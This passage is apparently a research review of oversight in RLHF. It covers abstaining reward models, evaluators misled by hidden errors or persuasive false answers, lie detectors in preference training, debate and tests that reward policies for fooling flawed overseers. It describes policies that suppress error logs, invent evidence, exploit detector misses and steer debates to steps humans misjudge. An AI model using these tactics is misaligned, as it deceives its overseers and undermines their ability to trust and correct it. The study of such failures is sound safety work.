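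The theorem also covers cases where no rule in the class is correct, but the exponential saving requires a bounded $\theta$ and inputs drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The algorithm also has to keep track of every rule that is still plausible, which is usually impractical. Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, found a practical algorithm for the case where the class contains the true approval probabilities. For each input, it computes the range of approval probabilities that fit the labels so far. With a margin of 5 percentage points around an even split, it would act like this:

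| Plausible approval probabilities | Action | Label requested |
|---|---|---|
| 70% to 95% | Approve | No |
| 46% to 53% | Abstain | No |
| 35% to 80% | Wait for more evidence | Yes |

In the middle row, the learner has established that people are split almost evenly, so more labels would be wasted. Zhu and Nowak proved that active learners that request a label whenever they are uncertain can get stuck on such inputs and neglect others where errors matter more. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) extends the exponential saving to neural networks, again using abstention.

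Abstention therefore saves labels in these proofs because nobody has to settle the abstained cases, whereas in Gleave's proposal people do. The proofs suggest that a reward model should distinguish cases where a label would help from cases where people are evenly split, and send people only the first kind. For the second kind, the training algorithm could give both answers the same reward. If the reward model sent people every doubtful output, much of the labeling budget could go to cases where they are evenly split.

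### When an adversary chooses the inputs

The savings above depend on random inputs, so they do not conflict with Tramèr's finding that abstaining saves few labels against small adversarial changes. An adversary can undo these savings even for a single threshold on a line.

If the limit is a whole number of headings from 0 to 999, there are 1,000 possible rules. A learner that picks its own queries can request a label for an answer with 500 headings, then for one with 250 or 750, and so on. Each label eliminates half of the remaining rules, so ten labels are enough.

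Now suppose an adversary chooses the inputs and the learner must never give a wrong verdict. The adversary starts with an answer with 999 headings. Only one of the 1,000 rules would approve it, but that rule might be the true one, so the learner says "I don't know". People reject the answer, which eliminates one rule. The adversary continues with 998 headings, then 997, and by the time it reaches 1, the learner has said "I don't know" 999 times.

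A learner that must always answer does much better against the same adversary, making at most nine mistakes. It gives the answer that the majority of the remaining rules give, so every mistake eliminates at least half of them.

A policy could produce a similar sequence without intending to. If the true limit is 999 headings and training adds one at a time, each new answer is just beyond what people have approved, and the cautious learner abstains 999 times. The small training steps that Greenblatt's argument favours could make this gradual drift more likely.

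*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) named and defined this strict form of learning. An adversary chooses the true rule from a known class, and then chooses every input. The learner must either answer within $\varepsilon$ of the truth or say "I don't know", and it sees the label only in the second case. A single wrong answer makes the run a failure. The learner must keep the probability of failure below $\delta$ and the number of times it says "I don't know" below a fixed bound. Goel and colleagues did not penalize abstentions on the adversary's inputs, but here every abstention counts toward the bound, as it would for developers who pay for labels.

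Some classes are easy to learn this way. Suppose an answer's score is a weighted sum of $d$ features and people report scores exactly. If an answer with headings and references scores 5 and one with only references scores 2, headings must be worth 3. At most $d$ labels then determine all the scores, whatever order the adversary chooses. Learning from noisy scores takes far more labels. Li and colleagues report a bound for this case that grows roughly as $d^3/\varepsilon^4$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 80 million labels for 20 features and a tolerance of 0.1. Even learning one approval probability to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 185 labels by their formula.

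Other classes are exponentially harder to learn without mistakes than with them. In the best case of the twenty-feature example, people reject any answer with a forbidden feature, and twenty corrections are enough. But suppose an adversary shows the learner every answer that has exactly ten of the features, and people reject them all. Before each label, the ten features in that answer could still be harmless and the other ten forbidden, because that would also explain all the earlier rejections. The learner therefore has to abstain on all 184,756 answers. Requiring an overseer never to err can thus turn Gleave's linear case into an exponential one.

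### Trading mistakes for abstentions

Allowing a few mistakes avoids most of these abstentions. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, studied a learner that may make up to $k$ mistakes and sees the correct label after every round. In a simple version of their strategy, with 1,000 possible rules and one permitted mistake, the learner gives the majority verdict if fewer than about 32 of the remaining rules disagree with it. Otherwise it says "I don't know".

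Each "I don't know" eliminates at least 32 rules, so the learner can abstain only about 32 times before its first mistake. A mistake leaves fewer than 32 rules, and the learner can then avoid further mistakes by abstaining whenever those rules disagree. This gives about 63 abstentions in total, or about 45 if the learner adjusts the cut-off along the way. Sayedi and colleagues proved that, for a class of $|H|$ rules and $k$ allowed mistakes, a learner needs at most $(k+1)\,|H|^{1/(k+1)}$ abstentions.

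| Mistakes allowed | "I don't know" at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999 |
| 1 | 45 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 9 | 0 |

Allowing one mistake saves more than 950 labels, while allowing a second saves only 15 more. In RLHF, this favours an overseer that occasionally makes mistakes, provided that no single mistake does irreparable damage.

The general strategy has to count rules, which takes too long for large classes, but Sayedi and colleagues also found fast algorithms for particular classes. One of them applies to the forbidden-feature example. The learner rejects any answer with a known forbidden feature and approves any answer whose features are all known to be harmless. Otherwise, if exactly one feature is undecided, the learner abstains, and the label shows whether that feature is forbidden. If two or more are undecided, it rejects the answer. When that rejection is wrong, all the undecided features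 are harmless, so each mistake settles at least two features. With twenty features, the learner makes at most ten mistakes, and mistakes and abstentions together never exceed twenty.

The learner's mistakes are all rejections of good answers, so it never rewards a bad one. This is useful in a reward model because a policy can exploit only overratings. But the learner discovers a wrong rejection only if someone labels rejected answers. If nobody does, the policy will learn to avoid answers with several undecided features. That might be acceptable, since the policy could still introduce such features one at a time, and each would require one label. People's real verdicts, however, depend on combinations of features, and no list of the relevant features exists.

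### Choosing comparisons in RLHF

Experiments on RLHF have mostly used uncertainty to decide which comparisons to show people. An early version by Christiano and colleagues sometimes did worse than choosing comparisons at random, but later methods have done much better.

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, had the small language model Gemini Nano write 100 answers to each prompt. An algorithm then picked two of them for comparison. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro played the part of the human rater, and the experimenters updated their own reward model after every 32 comparisons. They tested four ways to pick the pair:

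- Passive sampling takes two answers at random, as standard RLHF does.
- Boltzmann exploration favours answers with high predicted scores and ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax takes the pair whose outcome is most uncertain.
- Double Thompson sampling draws two plausible versions of the reward model at random and takes the favourite answer of each.

The last two methods need an epistemic neural network, which gives a range of plausible scores for each answer instead of a single one.

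Double Thompson sampling reached high quality with far fewer comparisons than any of the other methods. Infomax did worse, although it used the same kind of uncertainty estimate. Suppose one answer's plausible scores run from 0.8 to 0.9, another's from 0.7 to 1.0, and a third's from −3 to 0. Infomax selects the third answer for comparison because its score is the least certain, even though that answer cannot be the best. Double Thompson sampling selects the first two. A reward model that requested a label for every uncertain output would behave more like infomax.

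This experiment measured the number of labels needed to reach a given quality, as judged by the simulated rater. It put little optimization pressure on the reward model, because it trained no policy and the final system only returned the highest-scoring of 100 answers, which moves it at most 3.6 nats from Gemini Nano. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) applied Thompson sampling while also updating the policy, and reports positive results. According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), most recent methods add an exploration bonus to a DPO-style objective, which rewards the policy for generating answers that the comparisons don't yet cover.

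The largest reported saving comes from Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a nine-billion-parameter policy on up to 200,000 prompts, with one simulated comparison per prompt. Their baseline, offline RLHF, collected all its comparisons from the starting model, then trained a reward model and a policy once. Their method updated both models after every 64 comparisons and used an ensemble to choose informative pairs. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the performance the baseline reached with 200,000. They say earlier methods achieved two- to fivefold savings on a narrower range of prompts.

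Asghari and colleagues also predict a thousandfold saving, with a million labels under their method matching a billion under the baseline. They extrapolate to five times the largest number of labels they tried with their method and 5,000 times the largest number they tried with the baseline.

Not all of the tenfold saving comes from measuring uncertainty. Part of it presumably comes from collecting fresh labels throughout training, as Greenblatt recommended, and part from a small change to the policy's training signal. If $q$ is the predicted probability that people prefer an answer to its rival, the usual signal is $q - \tfrac12$, and the new one is

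$$q - \tfrac12 + \epsilon$$

for a small positive $\epsilon$. Without this "affirmative nudge", the policy's performance collapsed after some number of batches, even though new labels kept arriving. One possible explanation is that reducing the probability of a losing answer can move probability towards answers that nobody has compared, as in DPO. Whatever the cause, fresh labels alone were not enough to keep training stable.

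Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the comparisons. This did somewhat better than offline RLHF but was not competitive with online training that used a reward model. The reward model therefore saved labels at these budgets, which bears on Gleave's remark that developers might as well drop an inefficient one. The saving would be surprising if each of the reward model's errors needed a separate correction.

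The results are weaker evidence about exploits. The same simulator supplied the labels and evaluated the final policy, so an output that exploited a flaw in the simulator would have counted as a success. The ensemble members also share one underlying language model, and the method's label requests do not specifically target errors that all the members make.

Both Google DeepMind experiments used uncertainty to choose comparisons, but their reward models still scored every output during training or selection. Xu and colleagues' system is closer to Gleave's proposal because it passes uncertain pairs to a stronger language model. It outperformed random routing at equal cost, but this saved calls to the stronger model rather than human labels. Routing can replace human labels only where the stronger model agrees with people. That agreement needs checking, since Llama 405B failed to detect most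 of one reward model's exploits.

### Labels that carry little information

A count of labels only partly measures human effort. In Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, a simulated robot chooses whether to request approval, a correction, a ranking or a demonstration, based partly on how much work each requires. The method assumes that the feedback is accurate.

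Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, drops that assumption and treats human attention as the scarce resource. Let $\Delta$ be how much better one answer is than another in the judgement of someone who has examined both fully. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people choose the better answer with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$. Xing replaces this with

$$P(\text{person prefers the better answer}) = \sigma(\eta + \beta\Delta),$$

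where $\beta$ measures the attention that people give the comparison and $\eta$ is any bias unrelated to quality, such as a preference for a familiar format. An even split may then mean that two answers are equally good ($\Delta = 0$), or that people overlooked a large difference ($\beta$ near 0). The labels alone cannot distinguish these cases. In Zhu and Nowak's scheme, the learner would abstain in both and request no more labels, although the overlooked difference might be a serious error in a long proof.

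Requesting more labels of the same quality is an expensive remedy. Xing proved that the number needed to tell which answer is better grows as $1/(\beta\Delta)^2$ when that product is small. For a true lead of two points, no bias and at most a 5% chance of error, the minimum is:

| Attention $\beta$ | People who prefer the better answer | Labels needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 82 |
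| 0.01 | 50.5% | 8,100 |

These limits hold even if the learner chooses its queries adaptively. They may especially affect an abstaining reward model, because it sends people the outputs that are hard to judge. Twenty minutes of careful checking could easily be more useful than hundreds of quick votes, and methods that help people examine an output could save more labels than a better choice of queries.

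Uneven attention can distort a reward model even when it has unlimited labels. Suppose A is the best of three answers and C is the worst. People prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, because the flaw in C is easy to spot next to B. The majority is right about every pair. But the Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a single score, and in Xing's analysis of this example, B's large lead over C leads the model to rank B above A.

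Real votes show some sign of this. Xing examined 15,001 votes comparing 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. About 4.2% of the variation in the results was circular, meaning that no single score per model could reproduce it. Chance alone would have produced about 2.5% on average. Differences in attention could explain the excess, but so could pooling votes from people with different tastes or on different prompts.

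Response times might help to separate the two kinds of even split. In 31,854 trials that Xing reanalysed, 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The response time on a single trial gave a little information about the size of the difference, compared with almost none from the choice itself. Judging bars is much simpler than judging a chatbot's answers, so it is uncertain how well this would carry over.

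### The exponential in RLHF theory

Theoretical work on RLHF identifies a separate source of exponential growth, which is easy to confuse with the one Gleave suspected. It comes from the shape of the Bradley-Terry curve. If one answer's reward is 10 points higher than another's, people prefer the worse answer about once in 22,000 comparisons. If it is 11 points higher, they do so about once in 60,000. To tell these gaps apart, a learner needs enough comparisons to observe these rare choices, so the number of labels grows roughly as $e^R$, where $R$ is the range of the rewards.

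Chen and colleagues (2025) removed this exponential dependence with a different method of exploration. A simple calculation shows why the choice of comparisons can matter so much. Suppose developers have a ladder of answers, each one point better than the one before. People prefer the worse of two neighbouring answers 27% of the time, so every comparison is informative. If developers measure a lead of $R$ points by adding up the steps, the number of labels they need for a given precision grows as $R^2$. Comparing the two answers directly would take about 43 times as many labels when $R$ is 10, and about 240,000 times as many when $R$ is 20.

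Gleave's exponential comes from the number of independent ways an answer can go wrong. Suppose each of the twenty features changes an answer's reward by half a point. The rewards then span 10 points, and the factor $e^R$ is about 22,000. If each feature changes the reward by only a twentieth of a point, the range falls to 1 and the factor to 2.7, but the number of combinations to correct in the worst case stays the same. Removing the dependence on reward range therefore doesn't answer Gleave's argument, although it removes one reason to think RLHF must need many human labels.

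### A test at equal label budgets

The experiments on choosing which comparisons to label show that uncertainty estimates can reduce the number of labels needed when a simulated rater provides the labels. To find out whether abstention adds anything, researchers would have to compare reward models that are trained on the same number of labels but differ in how they handle inputs with high uncertainty.

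Gao and colleagues' method would make such a test affordable. Researchers could train three reward models on the same 20,000 comparisons, then give each one 20,000 more labels while a policy trains against it. The first would score every output and receive labels for a random sample. The second would also score every output but choose which comparisons to have labeled, as in Asghari and colleagues' method. The third would choose comparisons the same way but withhold its score whenever its uncertainty was high, and the training algorithm would give those outputs a low reward relative to other answers to the same prompt.

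Comparing the first two would show the benefit of better queries, and comparing the last two would show what abstention adds. The researchers would need to measure each policy's true quality and count how many of its outputs the reward model overrates, since two policies can have the same average quality while one relies far more on exploits. They should also run the test until at least one policy has clearly begun to exploit its reward model. If they stopped earlier, the third reward model might look worse only because it had withheld rewards from good but unfamiliar answers.

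## When people are deceived rather than unsure

The theorems on abstention mostly assume that people's labels are correct, or wrong only at random. A reward model uses signs of doubt, such as ties, split votes, or a labeller's "I can't tell", to learn where to abstain, but a person fooled by an output shows no such signs.

Suppose ten people judge each of these outputs, and the reward model abstains whenever they are divided:

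| Output | Is it good? | People who approve | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, accurate summary | Yes | 10 of 10 | Approves |
| Poem in an unusual style | A matter of taste | 5 of 10 | Abstains |
| Clumsy false proof | No | 4 of 10 | Abstains |
| Polished false proof | No | 10 of 10 | Approves |

A reward model that predicts people's verdicts perfectly will give a high score to the polished false proof, because their verdict on it is as predictable as the one on the summary.

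Abstention can help against deception that works on some people and not on others, such as the clumsy proof. Suppose an output's reward is the share of people who approve it, and abstained outputs earn 0. Abstention then cuts the clumsy proof's reward from 0.4 to 0 but leaves the polished proof's at 1. This might protect the developers, because a policy that earns nothing for clumsy deception is less likely to learn it. Or the deception that survives training might be the kind that fools everybody. Which effect is larger probably depends on how often the policy produces a polished deception by chance.

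### What the evaluator cannot see

One way to deceive people is to control what they see, as the simulated robot hand did by blocking the camera's view. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns in such cases. In their model, the policy causes a course of events $s$, and the evaluator sees only an observation $o(s)$ of it, such as a log file. The evaluator then holds a belief $B(s' \mid o)$ about which course of events $s'$ lies behind the observation. If $G$ is the true value of a course of events, ordinary RLHF learns

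$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid o(s)\big)\, G(s'),$$

which measures how good $s$ looks.

In the main example, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Installing only the drivers is worth 1 point, and installing both is worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails and the log shows the error, the total is −4. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because the evaluator dislikes hidden errors.

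Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. When the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, either the agent stopped after the drivers or it hid a failure. An evaluator who thinks these are equally likely assigns the log a value of $(1-5)/2 = -2$.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA with errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
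| Tries CUDA with errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF therefore teaches the agent to suppress errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that a policy looks better to the evaluator than the best policy does and makes the evaluator overestimate it more. RLHF favors suppressing errors unless the evaluator thinks that a log with no mention of CUDA hides a failure at least five times out of six, which would make that log look worse than one with a visible error.

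Suspicious evaluators cause a different problem. If the CUDA installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that silence hides a failure values stopping at −4.4. RLHF then teaches the agent to attempt the installation with errors visible, which is worth −2.5, just to show that it has hidden nothing. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They proved that when the same events always produce the same observations, a policy that RLHF wrongly prefers to the best one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The same holds for DPO.

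In the first version of the example, the evaluator knows that the silent log is ambiguous. An abstaining overseer could pass it to someone who can inspect the computer. If nobody can, the reward for a silent log has to be lower than the −4 for a visible failure, or the agent still has an incentive to hide errors. Abstention fails when the evaluator feels sure, for instance because they have never heard of suppressed error messages and assume that the agent simply stopped.

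### Correcting for what people believe

If developers know what evaluators see and what they conclude from it, they can work backwards from the feedback to the true values. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, the agent installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, an add-on that leaves no message when it installs successfully. A silent log means either success or no attempt. Python alone is worth 1 point, which developers can work out from the runs that the evaluator sees in full. Suppose that the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means success and values the silent log at 5.5. The value $v$ of a successful installation then follows from

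$$0.9\,v + 0.1 \times 1 = 5.5,$$

so $v = 6$. Ordinary RLHF would instead credit 5.5 points to any silent log, and the agent would learn to skip NumPy and let the evaluator assume that it was there.

The method doesn't always work. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely and values the log at 11, the true values could be 11 in both cases, or 1 without suppression and 21 with it. A policy trained on the second pair would suppress errors, and no amount of feedback could rule that pair out.

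Lang and colleagues proved a general condition. Let $\mathbf{B}$ be the operation that turns true values into the evaluator's expected values, and $\Gamma$ the one that adds up the rewards of single states into the value of a whole course of events. The feedback determines the true values, up to a constant, exactly when

$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma = \{0\}.$$

The condition is that any change to the rewards that alters the true values must also change at least one of the evaluator's expectations. When this holds, a small error in the developers' model of the evaluator's beliefs leads to only a small error in the values.

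They also ran four simulations, and ordinary RLHF learned a bad policy in all of them. Training with a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. The simulated problems are tiny, with only a handful of possible outcomes, and the developers know the simulated evaluator's beliefs exactly.

The result also suggests a new reason to abstain. A reward model given information about what evaluators can't see could abstain wherever several possible sets of true values fit the feedback but disagree, as they do about suppressed errors. It could do this even if evaluators were confident in every label. The main difficulty is finding out what people believe.

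Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, try to model evaluators' beliefs more realistically. People don't assign probabilities to whole courses of events, so the paper describes their beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the robot hand grasped the ball. An evaluator's score is the sum of the features' values, each weighted by how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present. Suppose an evaluator gives 10 points to a clip in which the hand is in front of the ball and only appears to grasp it. Ordinary RLHF assigns those points to what the hand actually did. With a belief model, developers assign them to grasping instead, so putting the hand in front of the ball gets no points.

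Ambiguity remains if the evaluator always believes that two features occur together. If every clip that seems to show a grasp also seems to show a lift, developers can infer only the combined value of the two from the feedback. Developers also don't have a list of the features that people use. Lang and Forré proved that a richer model of the evaluator's beliefs can replace the true one if it can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but present this as a preliminary idea for others to test.

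### People misled by ordinary RLHF

Lang and colleagues show that RLHF rewards deception when evaluators see too little. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect in real people who could see the whole output but had little time. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The passages came from the QuALITY dataset, and the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The programming problems came from APPS, which supplies thorough tests for each problem. The researchers could therefore check both the models' answers and people's judgments of them.

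They trained the question-answering model in two ways, once against a reward model fitted to human judgements of similar arguments and once against one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. They chose this reward because their evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

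Thirty-five native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. None of them knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
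|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for such arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more outputs after RLHF, although the models had barely become more correct. In the first row, evaluators did worse on the questions than a coin toss, which would have an error rate of 50%. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and tested them more thoroughly, so they weren't being lazy.

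The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read programs, so evaluators relied on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

Wen and colleagues asked evaluators how confident they were, which helps show whether an abstaining reward model would have had any doubt to detect. On the questions, RLHF increased the share of wrong answers that people accepted with 100% confidence, so the deception left no sign of doubt. On the programs, the increase came mainly at 75% confidence, so evaluators still had a little doubt.

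The evaluators' pay makes those figures hard to interpret. For programs, they earned \$9 for being right with full confidence, \$1 for being wrong with full confidence, and \$2 for answering "unsure". Someone with no idea whether a program worked could therefore expect to earn \$5 on average by claiming certainty, compared with \$2 for answering "unsure". The researchers designed the scheme to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the confidence figures as probabilities. Developers who want labels for abstention would have to pay evaluators enough to make admitting doubt worthwhile.

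The study has other limits. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the people who evaluated the questions did little better than chance even before RLHF. But when Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This supports the study's main conclusion, because it means the flawed reward was probably responsible, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

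Wen and colleagues also tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, could detect the misleading programs. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on the model from ordinary RLHF, the probe did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that this model did not represent its programs as flawed. A policy can learn that a style of argument earns approval without distinguishing false arguments from true ones.

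### Lie detectors in preference learning

If the policy represents the truth while it writes something false, developers could use its activations to flag answers that people would mislabel without feeling unsure. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, by Gleave and Chris Cundy, tests a scheme of this kind called SOLiD. Experts label a small sample of answers as truthful or deceptive, which developers use to train a lie detector on the model's activations. The detector then screens the rest of the preference data. Experts judge the answers it flags, and cheap labellers, whom lies can fool, judge the rest. SOLiD closely resembles Gleave's earlier proposal, but uses the detector's flag in place of "I don't know".

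For the experiments, Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each contains background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and its chief financial officer asks the app's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened lately. Simulated labellers score an undetected lie 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they choose an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie over the truth 12% of the time.

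Policies trained with GRPO gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time when the detector caught less than about 70% to 75% of lies. If the detector caught a random share $c$ of lies, a lie would score $2(1-c) - c = 2 - 3c$ on average, which beats the truth's score of 1 only when $c$ is below a third. But the misses weren't random for the policy, because training could select the lies that got through.

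Policies trained with DPO lied less than 25% of the time at realistic catch rates. Unlike DPO, GRPO trains on answers the policy generates during training, which gives the policy more opportunity to find lies the detector misses. A more accurate reward model generally made GRPO policies more deceptive, presumably because it reproduced the detector's errors more faithfully. If the reward model's own mistakes were the main problem, a more accurate one should have made the policies less deceptive.

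Deceptive policies still left some evidence. One policy, trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies, lied in 93% of its answers. Almost all of its answers scored below the detector's threshold, but many scored well above truthful ones. A lower threshold would have caught those answers but raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, a strong KL penalty, algorithms that explore little, and a separate monitor that plays no part in training.

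Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested the scheme on much larger models in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. They set the detector to catch 99% of lies and held every policy at a KL of about 0.15 from its starting model. As models grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% to 14%. This is encouraging, because larger models might just as well have become better at exploiting the detector. But if the detector missed a random 1% of lies, undetected lies could make up at most 1% of answers, so 14% suggests training still favoured the lies it missed.

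The team also tried giving flagged answers a low reward without asking an expert. This worked about as well when the detector rarely flagged truthful answers, and it needed no expert labels beyond those used to train the detector.

False alarms rose sharply when the detector's training data differed from the data it screened. The table shows the share of truthful answers the detector flagged at a 90% catch rate.

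| Detector trained on | Llama model | Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Other datasets | 3.7% to 14% | 43% to 67% |

For 31,000 truthful answers, a false-positive rate of 0.3% means about 90 needless expert reviews, and a rate of 67% means more than 20,000. The mismatch matters for RLHF because the policy's outputs change during training. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a detector on text from other models, then used it to screen an 8-billion-parameter model's own answers. At high catch rates, the detector flagged more than half of the truthful ones.

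More basically, someone has to know which answers in the training sample are lies. In DolusChat, every lie contradicts the background facts, and Hollinsworth and colleagues note that a monitor reading the text could easily spot it. Outputs that fool everybody have no correct labels to learn from, so the detector would have to learn from lies that people can check and then recognise ones they can't.

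In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies told by open-source models. On unfamiliar kinds of cases, these detectors were barely better than models simply prompted to look for lies, and larger prompted models often beat them. Detectors may also stop working if developers use them directly as a reward. Hollinsworth and colleagues report earlier findings that models can learn to evade a probe when training penalises them for triggering it, although a sufficiently strong KL penalty can prevent this. SOLiD uses its detector only to choose who labels an answer, which makes evasion less direct but, as the GRPO results show, doesn't prevent it.

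### Debate about the abstained cases

When a reward model abstains, experts can settle the case only if they can judge the output. For outputs they can't judge, Gleave's proposal relies on scalable oversight. In debate, the best-known form of scalable oversight, two AI systems argue about the answer and a person decides which one won.

Suppose the forty-page proof that no person can follow has 1,024 steps. One system defends it and another attacks it. The attacker claims that one half contains an error, then narrows the claim to half of that half, and after ten rounds a single step remains for a person to check. The defender can justify any step the attacker picks if the proof is sound, but a competent attacker leads the person to the error if it is flawed. The person's verdict on that step becomes a label for the whole proof, which the reward model can learn from.

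Debate can fail when people are confident but wrong. Suppose a proof has about 1,000 steps, and people misjudge about ten of them without knowing which. A person checking a random step would have a 1% chance of landing on one of these, but the debaters choose which step is checked. An attacker that has learned where people go wrong can steer every debate to one of those ten steps and defeat a sound proof each time.

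Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have made the same point about permitted error rates in general. A small error rate is dangerous if the AI system can choose where the errors fall. A system that is allowed to get 1% of 10,000 tasks wrong will probably do little damage if the hundred errors fall at random, but it could do a great deal if it makes them on the hundred tasks that matter most. Greenblatt's argument doesn't cover that case, because he limited it to low-stakes settings.

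In *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving looks for debates that reach the right answer even when people get some questions wrong and nobody knows which ones.

A simple calculation shows how redundancy could achieve this. Suppose 1,000 different questions each bear on the same claim, and people get ten of them wrong. If the rules pick three at random and follow the majority answer, the result is wrong only if at least two of the ten come up, which happens about 3 times in 10,000. Abstention would help too, because a question that people answer with "I don't know" can be replaced with another. However, redundancy doesn't help with claims that depend on one crucial step, or with human biases that affect most of the relevant questions.

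Debate can also fail because of the debaters' own limits. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into 100 parts, one of which is false, so that neither debater can find the false one. The honest debater can detect that something is wrong but can't locate it. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate to address this problem. One system, the prover, splits the claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a part and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

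The estimator can therefore doubt the whole claim without finding the false part, so its probabilities work like a graded "I don't know". If the claim has 100 independent parts and the estimator gives each a 99% probability of being true, the whole claim has a probability of $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If the prover can't find the false part either, it has no particular estimate to attack.

The guarantee for honest provers holds only for arguments whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. If the estimator gives each of the 100 parts a probability of 99.9% instead of 99%, the probability of the whole claim rises from 37% to 90%. A valid proof that needs all 100 parts is therefore too sensitive to such changes, and the prover has to find a less sensitive argument for the same conclusion. The protocol still needs a person to judge the last remaining part correctly.

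### Training a policy to exploit its overseer

Good results from one training run don't prove that an overseer is hard to deceive, because the policy may not have found the overseer's weaknesses. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* tests for such weaknesses by rewarding a policy for deceiving its overseer. It uses a simplified version of the party game Codenames, in which the policy gives a one-word clue and a program guesses words until it guesses a bad one. The true score is the number of good words guessed.

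The overseers were programs with built-in flaws. A negligent overseer ignored two of the four bad words, while a biased overseer considered all four but underestimated how closely two of them matched the clue. In some runs, the overseer scored clues directly. In others, a second AI system criticised the policy's claims about which good words the clue would lead to, and the overseer judged the criticisms. The researchers consider this second setup roughly equivalent to a one-round debate.

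The adversarial incentive rewarded the policy for scoring high with the flawed overseer and low with a flawless one. For comparison, a policy trained with a flawless overseer and direct scoring reached a true score of 3.29.

| Oversight | True score without → with incentive | Overseer's accuracy without → with incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring, negligent overseer | 2.78 → 1.73 | 43% → 25% |
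| Direct scoring, biased overseer | 2.69 → 1.46 | 41% → 22% |
| Criticism, negligent overseer | 2.95 → 2.87 | 91% → 91% |
| Criticism, biased overseer | 2.60 → 2.40 | 72% → 65% |

The damage can be hard for the overseer to see. With direct scoring and an overseer that ignored only one bad word, a moderate incentive lowered the true score by about 0.65 but lowered the overseer's own score by only about 0.05.

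Negligence and bias both lead overseers to make confident mistakes, but criticism corrected only the mistakes caused by negligence. As the researchers intended, the critic in the debate could point out a bad word that a negligent overseer had ignored, but a biased overseer misjudged the criticism too. The policies were small language models playing a word game with simulated overseers, so the numbers are weak evidence about human judges.

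The researchers expect that no protocol could easily correct a bias that everyone shares. If biases differ from person to person, dividing the judgements among several people might help. Different biases would also tend to make people disagree about deceptive outputs, and an abstaining reward model can learn from that disagreement.
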